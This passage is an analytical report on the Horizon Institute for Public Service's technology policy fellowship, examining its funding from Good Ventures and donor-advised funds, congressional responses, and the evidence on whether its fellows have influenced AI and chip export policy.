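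The first round's application form was more explicit. It asked candidates how their interests and plans aligned with Open Philanthropy's goals for the societal impacts of technology, and requested a short essay proposing one policy that the US government should pursue. Selectors could therefore see applicants' policy views, though a good essay question can test reasoning as well as agreement.

Levine's denial, which covered screening, training and placement, may be literally true, but Horizon's founders were applying the funder's published criteria. Open Philanthropy also said in 2021 that few people could run such a program, partly because they needed to know its priorities. Under the 2022 terms, a fellow could stay for a second term only if the fellow, the host and Open Philanthropy all agreed. Levine's statement didn't mention renewals. Horizon took over the program, so it isn't clear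 whether Open Philanthropy ever used that power.

On this evidence, the critics were right that the early fellowship selected partly for agreement about which problems matter. But the recruitment documents don't show that it required a position on any bill, and a person can think advanced AI deserves far more attention from government and still oppose Blumenthal's licensing plan.

### What Congress did

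The article led to no known formal inquiry into Horizon in 2023 or early 2024, and no known congressional hearing, committee letter or published ethics opinion from that period names the organization. Ethics committees also advise offices privately, so some senators may have asked for guidance about their fellows without any public record of it.

On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. They wrote about NIST's new AI Safety Institute, which planned to fund outside research, though the letter is easy to mistake for scrutiny of Horizon. According to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023), the members wanted NIST to award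 the money transparently and hold recipients to normal scientific standards. They wrote that findings in the AI safety field "are often self-referential" and that researchers disagreed about basic definitions.

The members asked NIST for a staff briefing on how it would choose recipients. Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding* (2023) reported that they wanted to avoid paying for invalid evaluation methods or for research that companies would keep secret. The letter was about research grants, and neither account of it mentions Horizon or privately paid congressional staff.

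The letter is relevant to Politico's larger claim. Bordelon had found a current or former Horizon fellow at the House Science Committee, among other places, yet two months later the committee's leaders publicly questioned the quality of AI safety research. If the fellowship was meant to make the committee reliably support that field, it hadn't worked, though a fellow could still have affected other decisions there.

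A critic could point to a different letter as evidence of Horizon's influence. In January 2024, Young, Heinrich, Rounds and Maria Cantwell asked Senate appropriators for $10 million to set up the AI Safety Institute, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024). Young, Heinrich and Rounds had Horizon fellows in their offices when Politico published its article, and Bordelon had also found a fellow at the Commerce Committee, which Cantwell chaired.

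But the senators argued on grounds of competitiveness that the United States needed to fund NIST's research to lead in setting AI standards. They were also among the senators most involved in AI policy, whether or not they had fellows. In February, House members asked for the same $10 million, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren signed that request after signing the December letter criticizing the field, so they evidently could doubt the quality of AI safety research and still want the government to pay for more of it.

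## Scrutiny and evidence of influence, 2024 to 2026

Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in late 2023 that Horizon now had to raise money widely. This can be partly checked against tax returns published since then, which show the source of nearly all of Horizon's income for 2022 but very little of it for the next two years.

### Who has paid for Horizon

Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, gave Horizon $11,837,990 for general support, which Horizon almost certainly received in 2022. Civic Intelligence's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reproduces Horizon's tax return for that year, which reports $11.8 million in cash at year's end and $11,937,990 in contributions, exactly the sum of Good Ventures' gift and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list of grants taken from tax filings, and the Washington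 Examiner both date the gift to 2023.

Another figure on the return confirms the match. To qualify as a public charity, Horizon had to calculate how much of its support came from the general public, excluding anything a single donor gave above 2% of the total. Two percent of Horizon's 2022 contributions was $238,760, and Horizon excluded $11,599,230. These add up to $11,837,990, so one donor supplied 99% of Horizon's first-year income.

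Gifts from later years are hard to trace because public copies of a charity's return omit donors' names. Outsiders can trace a gift only if the giver also files a public return, which foundations do and individuals don't.

| Year | Contributions to Horizon | From named foundations and funds | Through donor-advised funds | Other or unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $11.94 million | $11.94 million (100%) | None | None |
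| 2023 | $3.93 million | $0.14 million (3%) | Under $0.01 million | $3.79 million (96%) |
| 2024 | $12.56 million | $0.22 million (2%) | $11.23 million (89%) | $1.12 million (9%) |

The 2023 total comes from Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The 2024 total is an estimate equal to Horizon's revenue minus the $532,264 of investment income listed in Grantable's financial profile, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*.

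Nearly all of the 2024 money came through donor-advised funds. A donor puts money into an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction and recommends grants later. The filings list the sponsor as the giver. Three sponsors account for the $11.23 million: National Philanthropic Trust ($7.53 million), Vanguard Charitable ($3.40 million) and Daffy ($300,000). The filings therefore don't show whether the money came from one person or dozens, or whether Moskovitz was among them. People use these accounts for ordinary tax and privacy reasons, so their use isn't a sign that anyone is hiding something.

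About 43% of Horizon's contributions over the three years can be traced to a named donor, and 97% of that money came from Good Ventures and the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. The named foundations that gave in 2023 and 2024, such as the Packard Foundation and the Maurice Amado Foundation, contributed small amounts.

Grantable lists $6.45 million in 2022 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which also runs donor-advised funds, but that amount is hard to reconcile with Horizon's returns. The other two gifts account for all of Horizon's income that year, and the money from unidentified sources in 2023 and 2024 totals only about $4.9 million. The entry may have the wrong date, or some of the money may have gone elsewhere. The Examiner's statement that this foundation gave Horizon "millions more" may still be true.

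Horizon spent $222,005 in 2022, $4.21 million in 2023 and $5.24 million in 2024. The $2.66 million quoted for its first independent year matches neither of the first two totals and may cover a different period. Good Ventures' gift alone would have covered all three years with $2 million left over. By the end of 2024 Horizon had $19.9 million in net assets, nearly four years of spending at that year's rate, so no donor could do much damage by threatening to withhold the next year's funding. But Horizon has these savings largely because Good Ventures, one couple's foundation, paid for its start.

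Horizon says it accepts no government or corporate funding, according to fundsforNGOs' *Horizon Institute for Public Service* (2026). That policy would rule out a grant from an AI company, but not necessarily a personal gift from the company's founder through a donor-advised fund.

### Grants to the programs it resembles

Defenders of Horizon can point out that TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) also place technical people in government. Horizon has given money to both. Cause IQ lists $240,000 to the TechCongress Foundation as a "fellowship grant" and $150,000 to AAAS as general support. The largest grant, $543,982, went to the Federation of American Scientists, which has hosted Horizon fellows. The three grants made up about three-quarters of the grant money listed in Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another compilation of filings.

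The grants appear to date from 2023, when they would have made up 22% of Horizon's spending. Some of the money may have paid for Horizon's own fellows, but the grant descriptions are too short to confirm this.

The basic comparison still holds because both programs are older than Horizon. But a recent endorsement of Horizon from either organization would count for less than one from a program that Horizon had not funded. Counting only the people called Horizon fellows could also understate how many technology placements Horizon has helped fund.

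### The Washington Examiner's investigation

The Washington Examiner's 2025 article went further than Politico's in trying to connect fellows with a specific policy. It counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, along with placements at the Defense and Commerce Departments and the White House. Horizon had also placed fellows at think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation.

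Those numbers make it hard to describe Horizon as an arm of either party, but it could still have influence on one issue that has supporters in both. The article also doesn't name the White House office, so it is unclear whether the placement was at OSTP, STPI's main client.

The Examiner focused on export controls on advanced chips, which limit the AI hardware American firms may sell to China. Many effective altruists favor the controls because they worry about Chinese military uses of AI and weak research safeguards there. Horizon's profiles describe two fellows who worked on the subject. One, at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, did work "supporting export controls". The other, a data scientist at the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, studied whether the controls could reduce risks from AI combined with biology. Both received offers to stay in government.

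This is good evidence that fellows worked on a policy many effective altruists want. However, the bureau administers export controls and the committee oversees them, so a fellow at either would have had trouble avoiding the subject. The data scientist's topic, which combines AI and biological risk, looks more like an interest a Horizon fellow would bring to the job.

The Examiner's most serious suggestion was that a fellow hosted by the office of Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, might have helped shape the GAIN AI Act. Banks's office didn't respond when the Examiner asked about this. The bill, which Banks introduced in August 2025, would give American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the best chips. The Senate added it to its version of the annual defense bill. Earlier, while the fellow was in the office, Banks's staff had worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's staff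 on letters about the chipmaker Nvidia and China.

The fellow's role in the bill is therefore not established. According to the article, the fellow was in the office when staff wrote the letters, but it is less clear whether the fellow was still there when they drafted the bill. Congressional offices often ignore press questions. Banks, a Republican worried about China, also had his own reasons to support a bill that puts American buyers ahead of Chinese ones. Congress left the measure out of the final defense act that December.

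The article has stronger evidence of RAND's influence than of Horizon's. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a forthcoming executive action. Matheny founded CSET and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. But his claim was about RAND's research, and the Examiner didn't report that a Horizon fellow had worked on it.

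Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions, that hosts drive the fellows' work, and that its fellows and its "many donors" span the ideological spectrum. Outsiders cannot check the claim about donors because little of Horizon's recent funding is attributed to named donors. The claim about fellows has some support. An anonymous source close to Horizon and friendly to it told the Examiner that some fellows were skeptical of effective altruism and of export controls. Better evidence comes from essays that some fellows have published criticizing apocalyptic arguments about AI or opposing burdensome regulation.

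### What the alumni figures measure

Horizon reports more than 150 career transitions across all its programs. In its call for the 2027 cohort, which Binghamton University reposted, Horizon says that over 90% of fellowship alumni have moved into full-time policy and government roles. Both figures are self-reported, and the 90% includes jobs at think tanks as well as in agencies and Congress.

If the figures are right, few fellows treat the program as a year off before returning to industry. It's much harder to say how many would have reached similar jobs without Horizon. *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favorable review by the charity evaluator Founders Pledge, notes that less than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government. Horizon's rate is far higher, but its fellows had all applied for policy jobs in Washington and passed Horizon's selection process, while the typical AI graduate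 never applied for such a job.

A fairer comparison would be with applicants who narrowly missed selection, but Horizon has not published one. If, for example, 60% of those applicants were working in policy three years later, Horizon would have changed the path of perhaps a third of its fellows, which is still a substantial effect but smaller than 90%.

Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows, all of whom said Horizon had meaningfully affected their decision to enter public service. This is some evidence of a real effect, though people who have just received a salary, training and a new career may overstate Horizon's influence. Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows at the time of the review, and Founders Pledge judged it too early to draw confident conclusions about their careers.

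The count of 150 transitions is weaker evidence. Horizon's other programs include career advice and workshops, and a single coaching call may have done little to help someone get a job. Neither figure shows whether policy changed.

### Effective altruism as a political target

By September 2026 several senior Trump administration officials had attacked effective altruism by name. In the middle of the month the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Secretary Pete Hegseth had accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military, and Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, connects these attacks to the administration's resistance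 to AI regulation, which it fears would help China and hurt the stock market.

News coverage of the movement's money widened that month. In *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push*, Mizell (2026) reported critics' claims of a coordinated campaign and said that Coefficient Giving was considering a $1 billion AI effort. Two days later the Examiner published Crozier (2026), *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*.

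This climate is awkward for Horizon. Its 2027 call, which closed about two weeks before the slogan appeared, advertised the Department of War as a place where its alumni work. An agency can decline to host a fellow without giving a reason, so hostility could reduce placements without leaving much public evidence. No known report describes this happening.

No official or lawmaker is known to have named Horizon or STPI in these attacks, and no known congressional inquiry, current or planned, is about either one. Democrats will gain subpoena power when they take control of both chambers in January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what lawmakers say they will investigate. Its entries for November 22 and 23 are about Nvidia, its reinstated chief executive Jensen Huang, and the Commerce Department's enforcement of export controls.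 An inquiry into who shaped chip policy could conceivably extend to congressional fellows, but lawmakers have so far directed their questions at Nvidia and the administration.

Cause IQ lists Michael Kratsios, who now directs OSTP, STPI's main client, as a Horizon board member, but this is probably a database error. Horizon's 2024 return doesn't list him as a director, and ProPublica's *Michael Kratsios* lists seven outside positions from his federal disclosure, none of them at Horizon. His past seat on the board of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that has hosted Horizon fellows, is a weak link at best.

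Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is looking to hire his own fellow to work only on AI in the Congress that starts in January. Irwin (2026) reports in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that no House member appeared to employ such a person directly. Fellows paid by outside organizations don't count, because the member's office doesn't employ them.

Moran had already introduced a bill requiring AI companies to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and had co-sponsored another requiring them to be able to shut their models down. So he seems to want a dedicated specialist because of AI safety legislation he was already pursuing. Offices that took Horizon fellows may also have wanted them for legislation already under way. Direct recruitment also lets the member choose whom to consider, rather than starting from a pool that a private organization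 has selected.

### Testing the claim of influence

The claim that Horizon's funders have influenced policy is true only if the funders affected who became a fellow, Horizon got those people into useful offices, the fellows worked on subjects the funders care about, and that work changed a decision.

The evidence that Horizon's funder influenced the selection of fellows is strong for the first two cohorts and much weaker for later ones. Open Philanthropy published criteria for the early cohorts that asked for alignment with its priorities, and nearly all of Horizon's 2022 income came from Good Ventures. Horizon's board that year had three voting members, only one of them independent by the tax return's definition. Horizon later dropped the alignment language, says it doesn't screen for ideology, and told the tax authorities that it applies conflict-of-interest policies when selecting applicants.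 By 2024 its board also had four outside directors. A funder could still influence selection without giving instructions if it picked founders who shared its view of which technologies matter and they chose people accordingly. That would be influence over priorities, and the skeptical essays suggest that it doesn't produce uniform opinions.

**Selection to placement.** Horizon's effect is clearest at this stage, since it reports that nearly all of its fellows find a host. An office that can't afford a machine learning specialist will often take one who costs it nothing. Horizon can't put a particular person in a particular senator's office, because hosts can refuse candidates and fellows can turn down offers. Some fellows would also have reached Washington through TechCongress or AAAS. Even so, it seems very unlikely that all of these placements would have happened without Horizon.

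Hosts direct the work, but fellows choose which hosts to approach and, as Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, have a say in the subject. A fellow who cares about chip controls can seek a placement at the Bureau of Industry and Security and work on them under a supervisor's direction. There is no public evidence that a funder or Horizon has assigned a task to a fellow after placement.

A fellow's influence also depends on the kind of office. Irwin explains that technical knowledge in the House usually starts with committee staff, who prepare briefings that members' personal staff then adapt to the member's priorities. A fellow on the Foreign Affairs Committee may therefore reach more lawmakers, but have less influence over each one, than a fellow in a single member's office.

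The evidence is weakest on whether fellows' tasks affected policy. The Examiner found fellows working on export controls and an export control bill from an office that had hosted a fellow, but it did not show that a fellow contributed to the bill. Drafts, emails or an account from someone in the office could establish that, but timing alone can't because the policy has so many other supporters. When Nvidia reinstated Huang in November 2026, Republicans including the chairs of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the China select committee joined Democrats in demanding answers about national security. Horizon has placed fellows at both committees, but both also have strong institutional reasons to care about chips going to China.

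However, the lack of a proven case is only modest evidence that none exists. Advice inside a congressional office rarely becomes public, and Horizon has trained more than 100 people. If each had an independent 2% chance of changing one important provision, the chance that at least one had done so would be about 87%. The 2% is invented; at 0.2%, the chance would be about 18%, and nobody has the data to choose between the two figures.

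Horizon's supporters and critics both assume that its fellows affect policy decisions, but the published evidence for this is limited. Founders Pledge recommends the organization because it expects technical experts to help government make better policy, while critics object to who funds the fellows. Donors who find the evidence good enough to justify giving cannot consistently dismiss the critics' concern as baseless, though the claim that fellows have captured AI policy needs stronger evidence than anyone has published.
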